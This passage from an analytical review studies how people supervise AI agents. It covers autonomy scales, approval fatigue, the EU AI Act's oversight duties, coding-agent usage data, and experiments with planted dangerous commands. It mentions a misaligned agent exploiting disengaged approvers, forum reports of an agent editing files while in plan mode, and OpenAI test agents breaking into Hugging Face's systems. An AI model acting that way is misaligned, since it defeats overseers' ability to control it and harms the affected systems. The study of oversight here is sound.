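Both papers nevertheless draw on related work. Feng and colleagues take their definition of autonomy from robotics, citing a 2005 textbook by Bekey and a 2024 taxonomy by Kim, Anthis and Sebo. They also build on Morris and colleagues, who write in the abstract of *Levels of AGI* that they hope their levels will be useful in the same way as the levels of autonomous driving. Cihon and colleagues cite a framework for unmanned systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scale for medical robots, and SAE's levels.

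An autonomy scale can be reused without credit to its original source. For example, *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), which proposes six levels of agent autonomy, refers readers to ten earlier levels of robot autonomy and credits them to Beer and colleagues. Those ten levels have the same names, in the same order, as the levels in Endsley and Kaber's 1999 taxonomy, from "manual control" through "rigid system" and "supervisory control" to "full automation".

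A paper can cite the older work without using much of it. Liu and colleagues trace graduated levels back to Sheridan and Verplank, Parasuraman and colleagues, and SAE, and then adopt Feng and colleagues' five levels. Their 53 references include nothing by Endsley or Bainbridge. AI researchers have evidently taken up the idea of levels more readily than the research on how people perform at those levels.

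### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They illustrate their levels with a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The AI model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | How the user can control it |
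|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises documents while the user runs the project | Plans the work, and calls on the agent or approves its actions |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan and the output, and can take over any task |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking for expertise and preferences | Comments, requests changes or pauses the agent, but may be unable to take over |
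| 4. Approver | Carries out its plan, stopping for passwords, obstacles it can't get past and consequential actions | Answers requests, and can specify in advance which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Reads the activity logs and can press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues put the approver at level 4, near the top of their scale, because a level 4 agent asks about a few actions and takes the others on its own. The 1978 table puts a computer that needs approval lower on its scale, at level 5. An agent that requests approval for every action is closer to Feng and colleagues' level 1, so readers can't tell from the word "approver" how many decisions reach a person.

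That number matters because fewer requests may get more careful answers. Suppose that an agent asks for approval before a share f of its harmful actions, and that the user wrongly approves a share m of those. The share of harmful actions that go ahead is

1 − f × (1 − m)

If an agent asks about 80% of harmful actions (f = 0.8) and the user wrongly approves 10% of those (m = 0.1), 28% of harmful actions go ahead. An agent that asks about every action has f = 1, but the extra requests may make the user less careful and so raise m. Asking about everything is safer only if m stays below 28%. If m rises to 40%, for example, 40% of harmful actions go ahead. These numbers are made up, and neither f nor m can be worked out from an agent's autonomy level.

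Feng and colleagues present two open questions, which are how an agent can reliably identify the actions that need approval and how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". The second is close to the complacency problem, for which researchers had already tested partial remedies. It remains open for AI agents because a remedy that works for someone monitoring engine gauges may not work for someone approving computer commands.

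They also ask how a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, might exploit a disengaged user to gain more autonomy. The older experiments have no real counterpart to this. In the 1993 complacency study, the automation missed faults on a schedule the experimenters set, and it could not wait until the participant was busy. If an agent can predict when its user will approve something without reading it, an average value of m may greatly understate the risk.

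### Autonomy, capability and tools

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that a developer can make separately from the agent's capability. The developer can have a capable agent ask its user before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. This usefully corrects scales that treat more autonomy as the natural result of progress in AI. The idea is less new in human factors, where Parasuraman and colleagues offered a procedure in 2000 for choosing a level of automation.

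The test that Feng and colleagues propose for autonomy partly undoes this separation. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it gets level 5. Otherwise the evaluator allows the kinds of involvement typical of level 4, then level 3 and so on, until the agent succeeds often enough. Consider an agent with these made-up results:

| Help available | Success rate |
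|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Approvals | 85% |
| Approvals and advice | 95% |

With the same design, the agent is at level 5 if the required success rate is 60%, level 4 if it is 80% and level 3 if it is 90%. The test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, which depends on its capability. The test can also miss the agent that most needs supervision. An agent that never asks for help and often fails would not qualify for level 5, even though nobody can correct it while it works.

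Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which in practice depends mainly on the agent's tools. A program that can only do calculations but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. The 1978 table does not capture this difference because it describes who decides on an action, not how much damage the action could do. Parasuraman and colleagues considered the consequences of errors as a criterion for choosing a level, not as a separate scale.

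Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn agency into five levels of its own:

1. The agent works only with the information it is given.
2. It uses safe tools on the local system.
3. It can read outside sources.
4. It can make changes that are easy to reverse, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to reverse, such as a payment.

Safin and Balta argue that developers can't choose the two kinds of level independently in practice. A more autonomous agent gives people fewer chances to correct its errors, so it should have less power to cause harm. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run almost unattended, because it changes no official records. One that files contracts should first stop for approval or save its work as a draft. This is sensible engineering advice, though Safin and Balta present their chart of equally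 workable combinations as a sketch and don't derive it from data. They also point out that whether an action can be undone doesn't depend on who authorised it, so a person who approves a mistaken payment still has to get the money back.

Safin and Balta say the human observer can intervene at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, but in the original the user can only read logs and shut everything down. The level number thus had two meanings less than a year after the scale appeared, as happened with the 1978 table and its condensed version.

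### Users that are AI systems, and certificates

In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user can be another AI system. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. Sheridan and Verplank's table covers one person and one computer, so it can't represent this arrangement.

The extension is useful, but it weakens the link between a low autonomy level and human control. The medical agent could be at level 1, acting only on instructions, without any person seeing those instructions. Cihon and colleagues describe a similar problem in real software, where one agent talks to a person and runs many others without direct human input. An organisation that wants human oversight therefore has to check where the people are in the whole system. The experiments on vigilance and complacency tested people, so they also give no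 direct evidence about how carefully an AI approver would check another agent's work.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates as one use for their levels. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, a working agent and evidence that it stays at or below a particular level. That body would run its own tests and issue a certificate for the agent with its current model, prompts, tools and operating environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate. Developers who combine agents from different companies could use the certificates to predict how the agents will work together, for instance that nothing will get done if every agent waits for instructions.

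The renewal rule addresses the risk that level numbers become outdated without anyone noticing. But a certificate would only establish the user's intended role. The user of an agent with a valid level 4 certificate may read every request or approve them all without looking.

### Scoring code and assigning risk tiers

Cihon and colleagues tried to assess autonomy without running the agent. They inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agent systems, and scored each on five attributes: the actions it can take, its environment, how it coordinates its agents, how it involves people and how easily people can see what it is doing. Three researchers rated every application. Their agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

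Seven of the ten applications fell into the group whose agents never consult the user. The sample is small, and the researchers chose these open-source projects partly for their popularity, so the result doesn't show how common the practice is. Some applications also combined one agent that consults a person with others that don't, a mix the count doesn't reflect.

The 1978 table separates two cases that Cihon and colleagues' code scores place together in the lowest category for autonomy. Both can occur under AutoGen's "always" setting, which makes an agent ask for human input after every step. Normally the agent waits for an answer, which corresponds to level 5. If the developer has also set up an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay, which is closer to level 6, where an action goes ahead if the human does not respond.

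The code-inspection method can't judge whether users are competent to oversee an agent, a limit its developers acknowledge. They also wonder whether an agent that asks for approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several tools. That depends on what the clicks do. Inspecting the code can show that an approval prompt exists, but someone has to observe users to learn whether they read it.

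Liu and colleagues combine the autonomy level with a questionnaire that scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how sensitive its data are and how easily people can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, and so does autonomy level 5. They use this rule so that low scores on other dimensions can't offset one serious danger. In their examples, a decision-support system at level 1 or 2 is high-risk because it may handle regulated data, while a purchasing agent at level 3 is medium-risk.

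The purchasing example casts doubt on how reliably people can apply the questionnaire. Liu and colleagues define purchasing agents as able to carry out financial transactions, and under their criteria full authority to execute transactions scores 3. Yet they give the agent a 1 for its authority to act, the score for a system that only reads or advises. A 3 would put it in the high-risk tier. They acknowledge that different users may score the same system differently.

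Their autonomy dimension also gives the lowest risk score to systems that need a person for every action. This would make sense if people checked each action equally well, but the complacency experiments give reason to doubt that they do. An organisation could also lower its score by adding approval prompts that nobody reads.

### New names for older problems

Some newer terms refer to problems that researchers had already named, while others only sound similar.

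| Newer term | Nearest older idea | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping | Automation complacency and automation bias | Closely, if the person trusts the system too much; loosely, if a deadline or a manager discourages checking |
| Approval fatigue | Vigilance decrement and complacency | Loosely: vigilance tasks involve rare signals, while approval fatigue comes from frequent requests |
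| Human in the loop | Level 5 of the 1978 table | Closely, if a person must approve an action; loosely in machine learning, where it can also mean labelling data |
| Human on the loop | Level 6, or supervisory control in general | Closely, if the person has time to veto an action; loosely, if the person can only intervene after it starts |
| Human out of the loop | Level 10 | Closely; but the out-of-the-loop problem is about a person's awareness, and can affect someone who formally approves every action |
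| Escalation | A takeover request | Loosely: an agent may need only an answer, while a driver has to take the controls |
| Deskilling | Bainbridge's loss of manual and diagnostic skill | Closely |
| Canaries | Known targets inserted among real images | Closely |

"Approval fatigue" is the term most likely to mislead, because it implies that tiredness is the cause. Someone who approves a hundred harmless commands may be tired, or may have sensibly concluded that the next one is probably harmless too. A break could help a tired user but would do little for one who has drawn that conclusion, who may instead need fewer requests or better evidence about which commands are dangerous.

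### An argument from the older literature

Some recent work on agents does draw on this history. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, base their argument on Bainbridge's ironies and on research into situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that present-day agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them.

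Their argument extends Bainbridge's in several ways. She wrote about operators whose job was to monitor a plant. Users of an AI agent are also trying to get work done with it, so they must judge its actions while wanting them to go ahead. The agent may produce plans, messages and records faster than anyone can read them. For each approval, users may need to remember the overall plan, know what the agent has already done and anticipate side effects, and the authors argue that current interfaces don't support this.

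Mitchell and colleagues' most important addition is a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train AI systems or measure the systems' success. If tired users approve fluent summaries without checking them, the system may learn to produce more such summaries, which makes careful checking even less likely. The autopilots that Bainbridge's successors studied didn't change in response to their pilots' habits. The loop is plausible, and it can arise even if no developer wants inattentive users. But Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk and don't measure it in a deployed agent.

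Their general claim goes further than their evidence. Many of the studies they cite are about people who used AI to write or think, and who may have lost practice because the AI did the work for them. Those studies don't establish that supervising an agent has the same effect. A programmer who reads an agent's code carefully may even learn from it. The claim is most convincing for users who have largely stopped doing the underlying work themselves.

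Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. Aviation's safety record gives the objection some support, but the industry also redesigned equipment and required more training. Those measures are closer to what Mitchell and colleagues recommend than to waiting for users to adapt.

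Many of their recommendations have precedents in the older work. They suggest enforced breaks, regular practice without AI, a second reviewer for consequential actions, and approval requests that cover a whole unit of work rather than each small step. They also recommend that users record their own view before seeing the agent's and that oversight go to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the result. They classify these measures by purpose but don't test them as a set, and acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

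One of their more useful ideas is to monitor the overseer, provided that organisations measure the right things. They suggest tracking how often people disagree with an agent, but a fall in disagreement is hard to interpret alone because it could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Canaries, which are known errors planted in the agent's work, help to test whether the reviewer is still checking.

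Under signal detection theory, an organisation would also have to record how often a reviewer wrongly rejects harmless actions, to tell whether the reviewer has become less able to distinguish errors from harmless actions or more reluctant to object. Suppose a reviewer at first catches 84% of planted errors and wrongly rejects 16% of harmless actions, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2. Later the reviewer catches only 50% of planted errors. If wrong rejections have fallen to about 2%, sensitivity is still 2 and the reviewer has become more reluctant to object. If wrong rejections are still at 16%, sensitivity has fallen to 1. An organisation that counts only missed errors can't tell these cases apart, and may order a rest break for a reviewer whose real problem is pressure to approve.

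Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know about the canaries may also focus on finding planted errors that look different from real ones.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) makes human oversight a legal duty. It requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and operating critical infrastructure. The people responsible for oversight must, as far as is appropriate, be able to do the following:

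| Ability under Article 14 | Counterpart in the older work |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Monitoring |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias | Research on automation bias |
| Interpret its output correctly | The understanding level of situation awareness |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Intervening |
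| Stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure | Intervening |

Article 14 treats oversight partly as a design problem, as Bainbridge did, and doesn't leave everything to the operator's diligence. It also takes the term "automation bias" from human factors research. But making operators aware of this bias is a limited remedy, since training about it did not reduce errors of omission in the experiments by Skitka and her colleagues. A provider that responds to Article 14 only with a warning in the manual would probably not reduce those errors.

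For certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by face recognition, the article generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because, as the experiments with pairs suggest, a second person may add little unless they examine the evidence alone.

Liu and colleagues think the Act doesn't cover AI agents properly because it was written before they became common. The Act has no special category for agents, but Cihon and colleagues note that its definition of AI includes systems with varying degrees of autonomy. An agent that screens job applicants can therefore be a high-risk system. Overseeing such an agent in practice is harder, because a person can review one recommendation about one applicant, but an agent may have searched for, filtered and contacted hundreds of people before anyone looks.

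The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. The available evidence suggested that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a human overseer creates a false sense of security and can shift the blame for errors onto that person.

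The first objection only partly applies to Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective, so a purely nominal overseer would not satisfy it. But the article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch or how a provider should demonstrate this. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, similarly complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

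Green's evidence is consistent with human oversight being useful. An overseer who catches only 60% of a system's errors still catches errors that nobody else would. The danger is that an agency approves a system because it assumes the overseer will catch nearly all of its errors. Green therefore proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight can work, then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

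Mitchell and colleagues share Green's doubts but put more emphasis on improving the overseer's position. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, they argue that overseers need competence, the motivation to do the job well and an employer that rewards them for doing so. An agency could combine the two approaches by redesigning the job and then planting known errors to test whether the overseers catch enough of them. The approaches differ on what should happen if the overseers still fail, because Green's proposal would then bar the agency from using human oversight to justify deploying the system.

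## How people supervise AI agents at work: interviews and usage data

Autonomy levels and legal duties describe what a supervisor is supposed to do. Actual supervision of AI agents is best documented among programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers. Researchers have observed and interviewed small groups of them, and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has published usage data from its coding agent, Claude Code. The interviews help explain people's habits and the usage data cover far more people, but neither measures what share of an agent's errors people miss.

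### From five functions to seven stages

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, examined how well Sheridan's five functions of a supervisor fit the supervision of coding agents. They observed 19 developers who had at least three years' experience and regularly used coding agents. Each developer brought a task from their own project, such as fixing bugs in a trading system, and worked on it for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The developers then spent about half an hour drawing a diagram of how they supervise agents. The researchers derived a set of stages from the first eight sessions and revised it as they compared it with the other 11.

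| Sheridan's function | Stages for coding agents | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan | The plan also serves as the agent's first instruction |
| Teaching | Teach | Only corrections remain, usually as follow-up prompts |
| Monitoring | Monitor, Wait, Review | Developers often leave the agent alone, and check the finished work separately |
| Intervening | Teach or Manual Fix | Developers either redirect the agent or correct the work themselves |
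| Learning | Update Assets | Developers record lessons in files that guide the agent next time |

The first teaching step is no longer needed because an agent can act on ordinary language. SUPERMAN's operator had to turn a plan into commands such as GRASP, but a developer can give an agent the plan as written. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching".

"Wait" departs most clearly from Sheridan's model, in which a supervisor who sees nothing unusual looks again. The developers distinguished watching an agent from leaving it to run while they started another agent, did other work or watched YouTube. The time an agent is left to run is close to neglect time in the fan-out formula and carries the same risk, because an agent that goes wrong without stopping may continue until someone checks.

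Review became a stage of its own because developers judge most of the work after the agent has finished, by reading the changes, running tests and trying out the new feature. They can wait until then because people can usually test software before releasing it, whereas a pilot can't wait until after landing to decide whether to accept a descent. Review comes too late to prevent damage the agent does while working, such as deleting a database.

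Manual Fix is a form of takeover, but usually without the urgency that drivers face. Developers did it when a change was simple or would take longer to explain than to make. Update Assets is optional and moves part of the learning from the person to a file, so the agent may avoid a mistake next time without its supervisor understanding the code any better.

Park and colleagues showed all participants Sheridan's model before the drawing began, but told them they didn't need to follow it. The resemblance between the two frameworks is therefore weak evidence that developers would have arrived at Sheridan's functions on their own. The differences are more informative because participants made them despite having seen his model. Participants may also have watched their agents more closely than usual because they were being observed and had to think aloud.

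The researchers then used the seven stages to analyse discussions among developers on Reddit. In 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision:

| Stage | Passages |
|---|---|
| Review | 366 |
| Update Assets | 230 |
| Plan | 204 |
| Teach | 127 |
| Wait | 74 |
| Monitor | 73 |
| Manual Fix | 40 |

These counts measure what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The researchers also chose threads rich in such passages. Many of the developers tried to reduce later checking by planning in more detail, having other agents review the work, or setting up tests that run automatically after every edit. A few kept some work for themselves. One periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent to keep understanding the code, similar to the manual periods that Bainbridge recommended. Park and colleagues did not measure whether any of these practices catch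 more errors.

### Little monitoring and many shortcuts

Interviews from a year earlier also found that developers rarely watch an agent work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. They described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it and reviewing the result.

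Most developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. When developers noticed a problem during a task, it was often because the agent had been running unusually long. Correcting the agent at that point did not work reliably, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

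The developers relied more on review, but they used four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treating the agreed plan as a record of what the agent did | The agent may have departed from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests may not cover the fault, especially if the agent wrote them |
| Skimming summaries, explanations and parts of the code | A subtle error may look normal |
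| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area | The developer may be unable to recognise an error |

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". A record of this review would show that every line was checked, but not whether the reviewer could have found a mistake. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. Agreement is much less useful if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

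Even developers who knew the programming language found review difficult. Several found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and one spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. The agent might also alter other parts of the code while fixing a fault, so each correction may require another full review.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That view is reasonable when the shortcut is relying on tests, because good tests can reveal a bad result without anyone repeating the agent's work. But they did not record how many errors each shortcut let through, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the developers were complacent.

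The sample also limits the findings. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had generous access to AI tools. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's work, so the categories they found partly reflect those questions. Skipping live monitoring may have been sensible for the short tasks agents did in 2025, but it is riskier with agents that run for hours.

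### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The usage data show a similar emphasis on planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read the sessions and attributed each decision to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per prompt.

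Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Under full automatic approval, the agent acts without asking the user to approve individual actions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
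| Turns the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic reads these figures as a change of strategy: people stop approving every step, watch the agent and intervene when necessary. If so, users are moving towards supervisory control as Sheridan described it. The company also acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input, and Claude Code's settings at the time required manual approval by default, so people could only move towards less manual approval.

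The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Someone who uses an agent that heavily may always have wanted fewer prompts.

A higher interruption rate does not necessarily mean closer attention either. Suppose the agent needs correction in 10% of new users' turns and 18% of experienced users' turns. If both groups notice half of these problems, they interrupt 5% and 9% of turns, which match the observed rates. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, but some users stopped the agent because it was slow or they already had enough help.

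The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Half of all turns last under about 45 seconds, which makes that figure less alarming. Long turns matter more, and the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Outside Anthropic, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports low supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns. People who are little involved during a turn may still review the work carefully afterwards.

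### Approving 97% of prompts

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and attributed careless approval to "approval fatigue". In the August article, the company again suggests that many people approve prompts reflexively.

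The approval rate alone can't establish this. Suppose that a user sees 1,000 prompts, of which ten are harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but slightly overcautious | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.3 of 10 on average | 29.7 of 990 on average | 97% |

The careful reviewer prevents all the harm and the other prevents almost none, but their approval rates are identical.

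Nearly all the prompts may have been for harmless actions. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate covers other companies' uses of Claude as well as coding, and includes actions that would not have triggered a prompt. If the same rate applied to prompts, someone who answered 100 a day would see about one irreversible action, which is rare enough for the prevalence effect to be a concern.

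Learned trust is another possible explanation. A user who has seen hundreds of safe commands may approve familiar ones quickly but still stop at an unusual one that an inattentive user would approve. To distinguish learned trust from inattention, researchers have to show people a command known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, and most of them approved the command.

People are more critical of plans than of commands. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they don't approve every request automatically. But this may not only reflect closer reading, because a safe plan can still differ from what the user wanted, and users often reject a plan just to ask for a revision. Developers in both interview studies described going through several versions before work began. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take part in planning,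 but it doesn't show that they would detect a dangerous step in a plan.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about 5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule for a program such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. These settings are better evidence of trust or impatience than of momentary inattention, because people had to choose them. The 97% therefore describes only the prompts that people still received.

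### Mistakes about permission modes

Mode confusion could also affect users of AI agents, who might be wrong about which actions need their permission. There seem to be no published studies of how often this happens, or even any confirmed cases.

Some of the conditions for mode confusion exist in coding agents. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* states that a session's starting mode depends on the software version and, for older versions, on the user's subscription. In the coding agent described in xAI's *plan mode*, the user presses one key to cycle through several modes, and the agent can enter plan mode by itself when a task seems ambiguous. This automatic switch is fairly safe, because the agent can then edit only its plan until the user approves it. A user who wrongly believed that the agent would ask before acting would be in more danger.

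Claude Code's allow-rules could also mislead people. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user, and Claude Code suspends very broad allow-rules so that commands can't bypass the classifier. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Someone with a broad rule for Python who switches to manual mode to be safer may therefore lose the classifier's check on Python commands without getting a prompt instead.

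Users of Cursor, another coding tool, have reported that its agent made changes when it was supposed to be planning. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, a user reports that the agent left plan mode by itself and added files without approval. *Another PLAN-mode disaster* describes an agent that edited a file and ran a build command while still in plan mode. Both are unverified forum posts, and part of the second appears to be the agent's own account of its behaviour. If the reports are accurate, the software in the first case changed mode without the user's knowledge, as autopilots sometimes do, while in the second the user knew the mode but the agent did not follow its restrictions.

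### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026, partly because of a comparison with manual approval. For the comparison, the company examined sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if the damage was at least comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

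Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The main weakness is that the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If we count only the harm found in those sessions, then

serious harm per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

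If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, the rates of serious harm would be 0.063% and 0.072%, so auto mode would be slightly worse. The conclusion reverses whenever the system flags auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions. Anthropic's article gives neither the flag rates nor the number of sessions, so readers can't check this or judge how precise the percentages are.

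The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since users chose their own mode and could have chosen it to suit the task. All of them had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so they may not be typical users. In sessions with manual approval, some actions may have gone ahead without a prompt because broad allow-rules permitted them. Nobody had the chance to reject those actions, so any harm they caused is weak evidence of how carefully people review.

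Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and had decided to change the default. It ran both the safety system and the grading. The comparison gives some reason to think that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people typically use it, but it doesn't show that auto mode is safer than careful review. In its earlier article, Anthropic conceded that the switch is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

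### How long an unnoticed problem can last

Approval prompts and interruptions are useful only if someone is there to respond. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* give the following dates:

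| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–9 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

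Hugging Face stopped the intrusion about two days after the agents entered its live systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an automated system that used AI to pick out suspicious signals. OpenAI did not identify its own agents until nine days after they entered, a week after their access had been cut off.

Those nine days count as waiting time in the fan-out formula. A single incident in a research test can't show how long such waits usually last, but it shows that the wait can outlast the harmful activity, in which case being able to stop the agents makes no difference. According to Forlini, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded sooner based on some early signals.

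## Experiments on people who check AI

To measure how many errors people miss when they check AI, an experimenter has to know where the errors are, usually by planting them. Several groups have recently done this with programmers, doctors and members of the public. The older research predicts what they should find:

| Prediction | What it would mean for someone who checks AI |
|---|---|
| Misses increase with time on the task | The hundredth approval prompt gets a worse check than the fifth |
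| Misses increase as errors become rarer | People miss more dangerous commands if one in 1,000 is dangerous than if one in ten is |
| Misses increase when the system has been reliable, especially if the person has other work | An agent that has been right all week gets less scrutiny |
| Taking over is harder after passive watching | A programmer struggles to repair code that an agent wrote alone |
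| Unused skill decays | A doctor who relies on AI detects less without it |

The predictions are hard to test separately, because a longer session also gives people more time to learn that the agent is usually right.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

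They rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
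| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. So they were least effective on the allowed commands, where a second opinion would have been most useful.

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits the prediction about time but doesn't show what changed in the testers, because Anthropic did not report how often they rejected harmless commands. Suppose they rejected 3% of harmless commands at the start, giving a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9. If that rate later fell to 0.5%, their sensitivity was unchanged and they had only become more reluctant to object. If it stayed at 3%, their sensitivity fell to about 0.2, and they could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

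Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so comparing early and late prompts also means comparing different people. People who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. If they were overrepresented among the late cases, part of the fall reflects who they were rather than the effect of seeing 50 prompts. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of late cases or explain how the vendor chose when each tester would see the dangerous command.

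The setting could have affected the result in either direction. Testers had less reason to read a command than a programmer with access to a live database, because they had no data of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish the job and get paid. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was plainly dangerous. In real use, a dangerous command may look much more like the routine commands around it.

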